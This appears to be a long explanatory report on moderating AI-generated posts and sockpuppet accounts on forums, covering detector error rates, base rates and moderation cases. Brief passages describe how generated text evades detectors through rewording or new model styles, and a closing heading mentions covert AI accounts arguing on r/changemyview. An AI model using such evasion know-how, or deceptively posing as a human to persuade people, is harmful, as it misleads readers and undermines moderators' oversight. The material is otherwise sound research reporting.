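Wider surveys at least apply one method to a large amount of text. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) tested a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages, collected in July 2026, with a detector, software that estimates whether an AI system wrote a text. The detector found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of the pages. The sample included many old pages, and among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was more than a third.

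In Pew's January 2026 sample, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu pages. It had flagged about 1% of .com pages in January 2021, when very few web pages can have come from a language model. A small share of the later flags are therefore probably false alarms, but these can't explain the ninefold rise on .com sites.

Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, analysed 1,002,627 posts that users of its browser extension had scrolled past on LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit between April and June 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). It excluded posts under 50 words. The detector classified 13.8% of the posts as AI-generated. Among posts over 250 words, it classified about a quarter as AI-generated overall and more than 40% on LinkedIn.

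Reddit had the lowest overall rate, at 4.4%, but the rate was much higher for posts that start a discussion than for replies. Only 1.9% of replies were flagged as AI-written, compared with 11.6% of opening posts, and the gap remained when Pangram compared texts of similar length. Moderators who review newcomers' first posts on a research forum see mostly long opening posts, the kind with the higher rates, so a site-wide average would understate the share of AI-written text they review.

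Pangram sells AI detection, so it has an interest in these results. Its chief executive told 404 Media that AI content is "a tax on readers' time". The data came only from people who had installed the extension and agreed to share their results, and they may follow different accounts from other users. On the other hand, The Decoder notes that the detector is probably better at recognising human text than AI text, so the true rates could be higher. Pew's survey isn't an independent check, because its researchers used Open Pangram, a detector from the same company.

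Neither survey measured quality or counted the generated posts that moderators had already removed. A low rate of generated text on a forum's public pages could mean that few people submit it, or that volunteers spend time every day removing it.

### Fifteen posts a day

The workload from a queue depends mostly on how long moderators spend on each post. If 15 suspicious posts of 3,000 words each arrive every day, and a moderator reads 250 words a minute, reading them all takes three hours a day.

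| Time per post | What the moderator can do | Time for 15 posts | Time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Read the first 250 words, or glance at the headings | 15 minutes | 91 hours |
| 5 minutes | Read the introduction, the conclusion and a sample of the argument | 1 hour 15 minutes | 456 hours |
| 12 minutes | Read everything once | 3 hours | 1,095 hours |
| 30 minutes | Read everything and check a few claims | 7 hours 30 minutes | 2,738 hours |

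At one minute per post, a volunteer could do the job in a small part of each day. At 30 minutes, the forum would need about one and a half full-time employees just to handle suspicious posts from strangers. The LessWrong moderator who reported spending 5 to 15 minutes a day on a dozen posts was working at roughly the one-minute rate in the first row.

A moderator who reads only the first 250 words of a 3,000-word post has seen a twelfth of it, and has to judge it by its topic, style and opening. The moderator won't see an original result or a made-up citation in the second half, and so will reject some good posts that sound like a chatbot and accept some worthless ones that begin well. An honest newcomer can reduce the risk of being wrongly rejected by making the point early. One LessWrong moderator suggested using the first three sentences or so to explain whom a post is for and what it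 argues, but a chatbot can write those sentences too, even for a post that has no argument.

Whether skimming is worth the mistakes depends on the share of posts in the queue that are worth publishing. If that share is *q* and assessing one post takes time *t*, moderators spend *t*/*q* on average to find one good post. If 2% are good and a full assessment takes half an hour, they spend 25 hours on each good post, which few volunteers would agree to do.

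Suppose instead that moderators recognise half of the good posts in a one-minute skim. Finding one then takes 1/(0.02 × 0.5) = 100 minutes, plus the time spent on bad posts that pass the skim. Of about 5,500 posts queued in a year, 110 would be good, and the forum would lose 55 of them. If 10% of the queue were good, assessing every post in full would take only 5 hours per good post found, and skimming would lose more than 270 good posts a year. In that case, the forum might want to recruit more moderators.

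The LessWrong user who was willing to accept a 10% rate and the moderator who expected the site to collapse probably disagree mostly about *q*. Somebody could estimate it from LessWrong's public page of rejected posts. Reading 100 randomly chosen rejections for half an hour each would take 50 hours. If none were worth publishing, the reader could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all rejections were. That would be reassuring, but at a dozen rejections a day, 3% would still be around 130 posts a year.

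It's much harder to count the generated posts that get through, because somebody has to recognise them first. In *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere*, a reader reported coming across at least four on LessWrong in 2026, and a moderator there recalled some obviously generated posts that had reached about 20 karma. A moderator of r/news told Lloyd and colleagues that the team removed the obvious cases but must be missing many more. All the moderators' counts above cover only text that somebody recognised as generated, so they leave out the most skilful cases and may include text by a few people who write like a chatbot.

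### Checks before posting

Moderators would have less to skim if some bad posts never reached them. Reddit tested a feature for this called Post Guidance, which checks a draft against a community's rules while the user is still writing. For example, a community that requires every title to be a question can block posts whose titles lack a question mark and tell the user why.

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with 97,616 people who started a post in one of 33 subreddits. The experiment ran for 63 days, from July to September 2023. About half of the users got the new feature, Post Guidance, and the researchers followed each person for 28 days.

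| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Submitted posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

Users with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, yet slightly more of their posts stayed up. The number of posts removed by people or software, found by subtracting the last row from the one above it, fell 27%, from about 30,200 to 22,000. Removals by AutoModerator, Reddit's programmable moderation bot, fell 35%, and reports from other users fell 9%. Moderators spend time reviewing both, so the feature almost certainly saved them work. The remaining posts also attracted more comments and upvotes, although this advantage might shrink if everybody had the feature, since the two groups were competing for the same readers' attention.

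The number of posts and comments that moderators themselves removed didn't change significantly. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some users gave up when they saw that a post would break the rules, that others changed their posts just enough to pass the automatic check and left them for moderators to deal with, and that these two effects cancelled out. Among users who did submit a post, moderators removed 18% more from those with the feature than from those without it.

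This is much better evidence than people's memories of a busy month, though two of the researchers were at Reddit and the communities had volunteered or accepted an invitation to take part. It is less clear how well the result would carry over to generated text. The rules in the experiment looked for particular words or patterns, such as a missing question mark, and a chatbot can satisfy a rule like that instantly. An autonomous agent would try again. A message is most likely to work on sincere people who don't know what the forum wants, and many of the users whom chatbots send to LessWrong are like that.

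Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that future versions could use machine learning to apply rules that are harder to express as patterns. The EA Forum already does something similar. An author who saves a draft can see within a few seconds whether the forum will label it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Some authors will presumably then write the post themselves, and others will reword the generated text until the label disappears.

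## Detecting machine-written text

The label that an EA Forum author sees on a draft comes from Pangram, the commercial detector behind the LinkedIn and Reddit figures above. The forum's moderators had already been using it privately to settle doubtful cases, and the forum called it "remarkably accurate" but gave no error rates. Others have measured detectors' error rates, which vary with the detector, the kind of text and the model that wrote it.

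### Two kinds of detector

Older detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model works by giving each possible next word a probability, so software can run a finished text through a model and record how probable each word was. Chatbots mostly pick likely words, and people pick unlikely ones more often. The simplest method, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes, averages the logarithms of these probabilities and treats a high average as a sign of AI. Many detectors use a related measure, perplexity:

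perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to word *i* of *n*. If every word had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if every word had a probability of one in fifty, it is 50. Some detectors also look at burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies from one part of the text to another.

Human-written text can also be predictable. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that detection methods based on predictability fail on documents that language models saw in training, such as the US Declaration of Independence. In *More Human Than Human*, willfaitel reports that the detector ZeroGPT rated the Declaration 97.93% AI-generated. Plain, conventional prose can also look predictable, even when a person wrote it.

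The other kind of detector is a classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples to distinguish human from generated text. Emi and Spero, who work at Pangram, started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. They had chatbots write counterparts to some of them, for instance by asking a chatbot to suggest a title for an essay and then to write a new essay with that title. Because the two texts share a subject, the network has to learn how chatbots write instead of what they write about. Emi and Spero then ran the partly trained classifier on more human documents, had chatbots write counterparts to the ones it wrongly flagged, and trained it again on both. This concentrates the training on human writing that looks generated, which lowers the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags.

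Outsiders can't always tell which kind of detector they are using. The research group Epoch AI says that GPTZero, another commercial detector, relies on perplexity and burstiness, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews* describes it as a trained classifier.

A forum can now also ask a chatbot whether a text is machine-written. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that the newest chatbots do as well as specialised detectors. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Two years earlier, GPT-4o had been little better than chance. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta as naive for asking Claude whether AI had written a story it had published. One of the researchers works at Pangram, although the comparison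 was unfavourable to the company on price. Checking 1,000 documents cost $376 with Pangram and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. At Pangram's rate of 5 cents per 100 words, a forum would pay $1.50 to check a 3,000-word post.

### What a score means for a mixed text

Pangram gives each text a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how much a model contributed to it, using a method from *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025). *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) classifies scores up to 0.25 as human, from 0.25 to 0.5 as lightly AI-assisted, from 0.5 to 0.75 as moderately assisted, and above 0.75 as AI. A score of 0.6 therefore indicates moderate assistance, not a 60% chance that a machine wrote the text. Pangram's version 2 did give each segment of a text a probability, as *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes, so old and new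 scores measure different things.

Two texts can get the same score for AI editing for different reasons. *MixDetect* (2026) multiplies the scope of the editing (how much of the text the model changed) by its intensity (how heavily it changed those parts). A score of 0.2 could come from light corrections throughout (1 × 0.2) or from a model writing a fifth of the text from scratch (0.2 × 1). The first author may be a non-native speaker who wanted help with grammar, while the second may have let a chatbot write the conclusion, which most readers would care about more.

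Detectors can also mislabel parts of a text. A 2024 French journal article included passages openly attributed to ChatGPT. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 rated the whole document 93% human, and that some of the ChatGPT passages fell in segments it labelled human with high confidence. In another trial, the labels on unchanged sentences changed when the surrounding text did. One or two documents can't establish an error rate, but they give moderators reason not to quote a single highlighted sentence as proof.

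Light editing causes the most trouble for detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and on versions that a model had lightly refined. Neither flagged any originals, but Pangram flagged at least 64% of the refined versions and GPTZero at least 38%. A model had changed those versions, so whether the flags are mistakes depends on the forum's rule. A rule that allows polishing but forbids drafting needs a detector that can reliably distinguish the two, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews* concludes that nobody can currently enforce such a rule on peer reviews.

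One reason may be that AI editing leaves less of a pattern than AI drafting, as *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports. Edited texts still show some traces, such as the word "notably", which was 27 times as common in them as in human texts. Labels between "human" and "AI", such as "mixed", also produce more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked college application essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives when only the label "AI" counted as a flag, but many more for Pangram when "mixed" counted too.

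### Error rates on ordinary texts

Economists at the University of Chicago ran one of the more careful independent tests. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: news, blogs, novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. They had four models write a counterpart to each passage, then ran everything through three commercial detectors and an older open-source one, RoBERTa. With every detector set to flag scores of 0.5 or more, the results were:

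| Detector | Human passages flagged | Generated passages missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa missed few generated passages only because it flagged nearly everything. Originality.ai missed at most about 5% when Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre, much better than its result in the last column. Because a score of 0.5 means something different on each detector, they suggest that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can accept, such as 0.5%, then set each detector's threshold to stay below that rate and compare how much generated text each one misses. Pangram was the only detector that met the 0.5% limit and still caught nearly all the generated text.

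Pangram and GPTZero made more mistakes on passages under 50 words, the length of many forum comments. Pangram wrongly flagged about 2% of the shortest product and restaurant reviews, and GPTZero about 3%. Originality.ai rejected some of these passages as too short, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this comparison.

A year later, Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words from blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as machine-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. All three almost always caught passages that a model had written from a simple request. They missed 10% to 18% of the passages in which the model had imitated a particular author, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. Technical posts on an AI safety forum resemble the scientific passages more than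 the fiction.

Mathematical writing may be harder still. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught only 32% of generated proofs when given text extracted from a PDF. With a different threshold, set to flag one human proof in a thousand, it caught 66%. Language also matters. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of generated texts in languages other than English. In the same study, it flagged only 2 of 20,100 older web pages chosen as a control. Pangram advertises one mistake per 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder (2026), and tests like these suggest that the real rate for long, ordinary English prose is very low.

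Detectors still disagree about individual texts. In a comparison of 1,466 quantum physics abstracts from April 2026, peterse (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero gave the same verdict on 83%. Of the other 246, GPTZero alone flagged 225 and Pangram alone flagged 21. At least one detector was wrong about each of these 246, but the comparison can't show which, because nobody knows who wrote the abstracts. In peterse's view, detectors are more useful for following trends than for judging a particular paper.

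### New models and rewritten text

A detector may work for a year and then fail when a new model is released. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 PNAS abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. They then trained detectors only on a company's earlier models and tested them on its next one, with a false positive rate of 1%. For 18 of 20 versions, the detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites. But they caught only 27% from GPT-5 and 4% from Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. These were the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Time alone mattered less.

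Adding detectors for every model didn't solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno flagged every abstract that at least one of 23 specialised detectors picked out, they caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged one in eight human-written abstracts. They also trained a single detector on all 23 versions, which rarely flagged human text but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram 3.3.2 similarly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts (0.02%) but missed between 6.5% and 80% of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them. The rewrites were new versions of human-written text, which are probably harder to detect than text that a model wrote from scratch. Pangram has since replaced that version. Earlier in 2026, after the release of GPT-5.4, *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) had also found that Pangram recognised AI involvement in only 34% of that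 model's abstracts. Pangram listed better detection of GPT-5.4 among the improvements in its May release. A forum that relies on a detector therefore has to expect a few weeks or months of poor detection whenever a model with a new style becomes popular.

Ren and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on what any detector can do. Take a detector's accuracy on human texts and its accuracy on generated texts, and average the two. The result can't exceed

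(1 + *TV*)/2,

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 1 if human and generated texts never look the same and 0 if they are statistically identical. With a distance of 0.6, the best possible detector averages 80%. Rewriting can bring generated text closer to human text and so lower this limit. It can also simply produce text unlike anything in the detector's training data.

The second problem seems to be the main one so far. Ren and colleagues could separate human and generated abstracts almost perfectly, even with texts as short as a sentence, when they trained a detector on the right examples. But the right examples are getting harder to find. Human style also changes, and a statistical method they trained on abstracts from 2010 estimated that a model had written 15% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true figure was close to zero. Developers who want recent human writing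 to train on now have to make sure that a human wrote it.

### People who know the style

Moderators often rely on their own judgment to spot generated text, and some people are very good at it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid annotators to judge 300 nonfiction articles, half of them generated under the same titles and subtitles as the human ones. The majority vote of five annotators who often wrote or edited with chatbots was wrong about only one of the 300. Four annotators who rarely or never wrote with chatbots judged a first batch of 60 and did no better than chance. They mistook about half of the human articles for generated ones, and were nearly as confident as the frequent users.

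The experts explained each decision, and vocabulary came up most often:

| Clue | Share of explanations | What the experts looked for in generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Favourite words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only … but also", and lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Hardly any mistakes |
| Originality | 24% | Safe writing without humour or surprises |
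| Quotations | 22% | Speakers who all sound alike |

Wikipedia's editors have compiled a similar guide, *Signs of AI writing*. Forum moderators also look at content. The EA Forum describes posts that look well made but, on closer reading, contain a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas plus padding. Padding takes longer to notice than a word that AI overuses, but it gives the moderator a good reason to reject the post even if a person wrote it.

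Individual experts were much less reliable than the vote. One wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. Another took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and caught only 5 of the 30 articles from o1-pro, an OpenAI model that used them freely. If five people each make mistakes 10% of the time, independently, a majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But moderators who have all learned the same rule of thumb don't make independent mistakes. In an older study that Stanford HAI describes, people who judged short texts by eye largely agreed but relied on the same wrong clues, such as informal language and mentions of family life, which they took as signs of a human author.

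Russell and colleagues paid $2 for each judgement and concluded that manual review can't keep up with forum moderation. That is true of a large site, but an expert forum could still ask three or more experienced readers to independently judge the few cases that an author disputes.

### Careful prose and non-native writers

Newcomers to LessWrong sometimes complain that their careful writing gets flagged as machine-written. They learned at school or university to write structured, impersonal prose with plenty of dashes, and chatbots write in much the same way. They say that because the forum wants well-organised arguments, its moderators risk rejecting the people it should most want to attract.

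Tests of the best detectors give this complaint little support. Scientific abstracts are among the most formal and structured texts, and Pangram flagged only one of the 5,000 that Nakajima and Mizuno gave it. But a community may use a worse detector, or a moderator may treat dashes as a sign of machine writing. When the experts in Russell's experiment wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used "delve" or "crucial". Masrour and colleagues also warn that Pangram produces more false positives on bullet-point lists, instructions, templates and dense equations, all of which are common in research notes.

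The best-known wrongful flags involve people writing in a second language. In 2023, researchers tested several detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and found a consistent bias against these writers. Emi and Spero suggest that the essays' simple language caused this bias, which makes sense for detectors that measure predictability. GPTZero updated its software later that year, but by Emi and Spero's count it still flagged 7.7% of the essays, or 1.1% excluding those it labelled only as possible AI. Pangram flagged none of the TOEFL essays, none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities.

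The company ran these tests on its own product, and zero flags among 91 essays is compatible with a true flag rate of up to about 3%. The larger sets are much stronger evidence. The 2023 finding was right about the detectors of its time, but people shouldn't cite it as a fact about the best ones today.

Non-native writers also have more reason to use software, so they still face a higher risk. Someone who asks a model to correct the grammar of their own text may well get an "AI-assisted" label, as the refined abstracts did. Machine translation is less of a problem. Pangram 3.3 flagged 0.17% of academic texts run through Google Translate, compared with 0.02% of ordinary academic texts in English. Pangram acknowledged a slight rise in such errors with that version.

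### The same flag on a newcomer and a regular

How much a moderator should trust a flag depends on how common generated text is among the posts being checked. Suppose a detector misses 10% of generated posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. Those error rates are worse than Pangram's on ordinary prose, but could be about right for an unfamiliar model or an unusual format. Suppose also that new users submit 20 posts, 80% of them generated, while established users submit 100, 5% of them generated.

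| | New users | Established users |
|---|---|---|
| Generated posts | 16 | 5 |
| Human posts | 4 | 95 |
| Generated posts flagged | 14.4 | 4.5 |
| Human posts flagged | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 0.6% | 30% |
| Share of unflagged posts that are generated | 29% | 0.5% |

Almost every flag on a new user's post is right, but about three in ten flags on established users' posts are wrong. The detector is equally accurate for both groups, but established users' posts include so many more written by humans that a 2% error rate produces 1.9 false alarms for every 4.5 correct flags. A new user's post that passes the check still has a 29% chance of being generated (last row), so passing shouldn't count for much.

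A forum that applies one threshold to everyone will therefore either falsely accuse too many established users or let through too many generated posts by new users. A stricter setting might flag only 0.2% of human posts but miss 30% of generated ones. Among established users, the share of flags that are wrong would fall from 30% to 5%. Among new users, the detector would catch 11.2 generated posts instead of 14.4, leaving moderators to find the rest. The forum could use the looser setting for new users and the stricter one for established users, or use one setting for everyone and treat a flag on an established user only as a reason to look more closely.

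This is a little unfair, because a regular who posts generated text is more likely to get away with it. It's also hard on honest newcomers. They have the same 2% chance of a false alarm as everyone else under the looser setting, but moderators have much more reason to disbelieve them when they protest. If 20 new users post each day, about 29 people a year will be in this position. A forum that automatically rejects flagged posts needs to let these people appeal to a person who will read what they wrote.

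A lower error rate would remove most of the difficulty. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.02% of human posts, as Pangram did with the PNAS abstracts, fewer than 1 in 200 flags on established users would be wrong. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram in 2026 to screen one track and rejected 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of the total. If about 800 of the submissions were written by humans, a false positive rate of 2% would mean 16 wrongful rejections, while a rate of 0.02% would probably mean none. According to willfaitel, Vanderbilt University calculated that even its detector's advertised error rate would mean hundreds of false accusations across 75,000 student papers a year, and switched the detector off.

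### What a flag leaves open

Even a correct flag shows moderators only how the text was produced. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* asks what anyone would learn about the reasoning in a text if software attributed every sentence perfectly. Forum moderators would learn very little, because people and models can both write up sound arguments and bad ones.

A detector's flag on an abstract is weak evidence of the paper's quality, because a researcher may let a model write the abstract of a paper that took months of real work. On SciRate, a site where quantum physicists vote for interesting preprints, peterse compared papers from April 2026 whose abstracts a detector had flagged as machine-written with papers whose abstracts it had classified as human-written. The two groups received similar numbers of votes, though votes are a rough measure of quality.

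Software has also begun to estimate where the ideas in a text came from. Desai and colleagues asked chatbots to judge separately who had written the words and who had decided what to say. GPT-6.1 Sol was right about the ideas 90% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did better on a smaller sample. The hardest cases were texts in which a person had written up a model's ideas in their own words. On these, Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas 98% of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 was right only 64% of the time. Most of this evidence comes from stories, essays and news, and it's unclear how well it applies to an argument about AI alignment that has passed through several conversations. A moderator who knew that a model had suggested an idea would still have to judge whether the idea was any good.

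A detector's score also doesn't show whether the person who posted something has checked it and would defend it. Neel Nanda's dictated posts could get a high score, although he checked them and would defend what they say. A member who rewords a chatbot's claims without checking them could get a low one. To find out whether someone can defend a post, a reader has to ask them about it.

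## Sockpuppets: one operator behind several accounts

Someone who runs five accounts and writes every comment by hand will pass any detector of generated text. Moderators therefore look for sockpuppets in records of who posted and voted, when, and from where.

### What counts as a sockpuppet

*An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) defines a sockpuppet as any account whose operator runs another in the same community, so the term covers harmless accounts too. A member might keep one account for research and another for small talk. Wikipedia editors sometimes use a separate account for politically contentious articles because governments have imprisoned people for editing the site. But the EA Forum's moderators have punished people for using a second account to vote twice on the same item, and for posing as two people in one thread.

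Ban evasion means returning under a new name after a ban. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (Raszewski and De Kock, 2025) distinguishes it from sockpuppetry by requiring that a sockpuppeteer's accounts were active during the same period. The evidence also differs, because accounts that are active together may vote on the same posts, while an evader's old account has gone silent by the time the new one appears.

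A bot is an account that software runs. One person can openly run a single bot, or operate five sockpuppets by hand. Security researchers use the term "Sybil attack" for creating many false identities to gain influence, whether people or programs operate the accounts.

### How few votes it takes

Most posts on a small forum get only a few votes. Suppose a new post has five upvotes and three downvotes, each worth 1, for a score of 2. An operator with three extra accounts can lower it to −1 or raise it to 5. If those accounts can cast strong votes worth 2 each, the operator can set the score anywhere from −4 to 8. On a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes, three strong downvotes would only lower the score from 20 to 14, which few readers would notice.

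A couple of votes can also make a mediocre post look like a good one. If eight people vote on a post and each is as likely to vote up as down, the post has about a 14% chance of scoring 4 or higher, which takes at least six upvotes. Two additional upvotes from sockpuppets raise that chance to 36%, and four raise it to 64%.

### 3,656 accounts on nine sites

Disqus, a company that runs comment sections for other websites, gave Kumar and colleagues complete records from nine communities. The communities included the comment sections of CNN, Breitbart, Fox News and NPR, and of sites about pop music, baseball and video games. Together they had 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts.

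Nobody had a list of confirmed sockpuppets, so Kumar and colleagues adapted a method that Wikipedia's administrators use. They counted two accounts as sockpuppets if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) within 15 minutes of each other. They first discarded the 5% of accounts that had used the most addresses, and the busiest 5% of addresses, because a whole office or even a country can share one address.

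This rule found 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most of them pairs. That is about one account in 800, but the rule is strict. It misses accounts that someone used once and abandoned, and operators who use a different connection for each account.

The accounts in a pair behaved very differently from two ordinary users picked at random:

| Average per pair | Sockpuppets | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
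| Comment threads in which both posted | 6.57 | 0.33 |
| Posts in the same discussion within 15 minutes | 7.8 | 4.28 |
| Votes on each other's posts | 9.35 | 0.40 |
| Share of those votes that were upvotes | 98.7% | 95.2% |

One account in each pair usually did most of the posting, and the other mainly supported it. The less active account voted for the main one about three times as often as the main one voted for it.

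Kumar and colleagues found little sign that operators keep one respectable account and one for bad behaviour. Posts from the two accounts in a pair were more like each other than like an ordinary user's. But sockpuppets' writing differed only slightly from everyone else's. For example, "I" made up 7.6% of sockpuppets' words and 7.4% of ordinary users' words.

About 70% of the groups used clearly different display names, and Kumar and colleagues call these accounts pretenders. The rest had nearly identical names, so their operators probably weren't trying to fool anyone. Moderators deleted 11% of pretenders' posts and 8% of the others'. In 30% of cases one sockpuppet supported another's argument. In 10% it argued against the other, sometimes so badly that the operator may have been trying to discredit the view it was defending.

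### Single accounts and pairs

Kumar and colleagues then trained software to recognise sockpuppets and measured its success by AUC (area under the ROC curve). This is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen sockpuppet a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary account. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

For single accounts, the software's AUC was 0.68, which means that when it compared a sockpuppet with an ordinary account, it ranked the ordinary account as more suspicious about a third of the time. The AUC was 0.90 when it distinguished sockpuppet pairs from pairs that included an ordinary user. Records of activity, such as how often the two accounts posted in the same threads, were the most useful evidence.

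The second result partly reflects how the study identified sockpuppets. Its rule required the accounts to post in the same discussions at about the same time, so software that looks for shared discussions was bound to do well. The rule also left out operators who keep their accounts apart.

Even a good test of whether two accounts share an operator is hard to use on a whole forum, because there are so many pairs to compare. A forum with 1,000 active accounts has 499,500 pairs. If ten of those pairs share an operator, a test that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 5,000 innocent pairs. If moderators already suspect one account, they only need to compare it with 999 others, and the same test produces about ten false alarms, which they could check by hand.

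On Wikipedia, an editor who suspects sockpuppetry accuses particular accounts and presents evidence to an administrator, who may also consult technical logs. Raszewski and De Kock built software to help with these cases, using records from 23,610 past investigations. Because operators have different habits, they trained a separate model for each case on the accused account with the most edits. One account provides little text, so they started each model from one already trained on thousands of other cases. They then tested whether the model could distinguish the other sockpuppets' edits from innocent people's edits, using the article's title and the short note that editors write to explain a change.

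The AUC was 0.79 with the practice and 0.68 without it. But only 69% of the edits that the software flagged came from sockpuppets, in a test where about a third of all edits did. Sockpuppet edits would make up a much smaller share on the live site, so fewer of the flags would be correct. About a quarter of the edits had no explanatory note. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the software can't replace human investigators, though it could supply extra evidence or suggest accounts to look at. They also warn that it might expose people who have a good reason for a second account.

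### The downvoter who kept coming back

In July 2014, LessWrong permanently banned a user for what its moderators call retributive downvoting. After a disagreement, the user would downvote the other person's entire comment history, including comments on unrelated subjects. The victim could lose hundreds of karma points in a few hours. New members couldn't tell that one person was responsible and might think the whole community disliked them.

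The user kept returning under new names and doing the same thing. In 2016, a moderator banned two more of the accounts and said that the attacks had helped drive political debate off the site, because even people who agreed with the user found such debates unpleasant.

The case involved sockpuppetry as well as ban evasion. At the time, members needed karma to downvote but not to upvote, so new accounts were most useful for raising the user's own scores. One member had noticed that many of the user's comments had about half a dozen suspicious upvotes. Another believed that sockpuppets had cancelled out downvotes from at least 20 people on a recent post.

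Some members suggested restricting voting to people with at least 250 karma. That would have made the abuse much harder but also taken the vote away from many honest members, and nobody in the discussion knew how many votes came from people below that level. The moderator wanted software that would report suspicious patterns, because banning an account took a few seconds but confirming that its owner had abused the votes meant searching a complicated database by hand. The moderator also suspected that ordinary members voted too little, which gave one determined person a large share of all votes.

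### Two hundred double votes on the EA Forum

The EA Forum's moderators banned one user for six months because they believed the person had, on more than 200 occasions, used two accounts to vote on the same post or comment. Several of those votes were for the user's own comments. The moderators found this while investigating suspicious voting patterns.

Some moderators had conflicts of interest with this user, so only part of the team learned who it was. The moderators who decided on the ban saw anonymised records. The user appealed, and the moderators offered to publish a response.

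Other penalties varied with the scale of the abuse. One user received a one-month ban for 12 double votes in one day. Another received an indefinite ban for using eight accounts to vote against an organisation's posts and comments and in favour of its critics.

The forum's rules let moderators use three kinds of record: the IP address behind a post or comment, a user's voting history, and the names of everyone who voted on an item. Moderators may use them only when they have strong reason to suspect sockpuppets, mass downvoting or ban evasion, or when there is a severe safety concern. To see the records, they must ask one of the forum's engineers, who normally shows them anonymised data first. If the case looks serious, a few moderators learn the names. One moderator estimated that they examine somebody's voting history no more than once or twice a month.

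One member disliked this monitoring and said it would discourage them from writing anything sensitive in a private message. A moderator reassured them that moderators can't read those messages. The member then asked what would make moderators suspicious enough to look at someone's votes. A moderator replied that the rules are deliberately vague because a precise answer would help people avoid the checks. That reason is sensible, but members still have to trust the moderators to apply the limits properly. They have some grounds for that trust, because one engineer holds the data and other people make the decision.

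Moderators also have to decide how sure they need to be before suspending an account. The EA Forum's moderators suspended several accounts they suspected were duplicates of one banned user. They weren't more than 99% certain about any single account, but they were about 99% certain that at least one belonged to that user. Moderators can be this certain about a group while having much more doubt about each account in it. If five accounts each have a 60% chance of belonging to someone, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, yet two of the five would probably belong to innocent people. The moderators invited the owners to write in if they had made a mistake, and the banned user later admitted to creating some of the accounts.

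### The covert accounts on r/changemyview

The best-known case of covert AI accounts run by one team comes from r/changemyview, a subreddit with nearly four million members. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a symbol called a delta.

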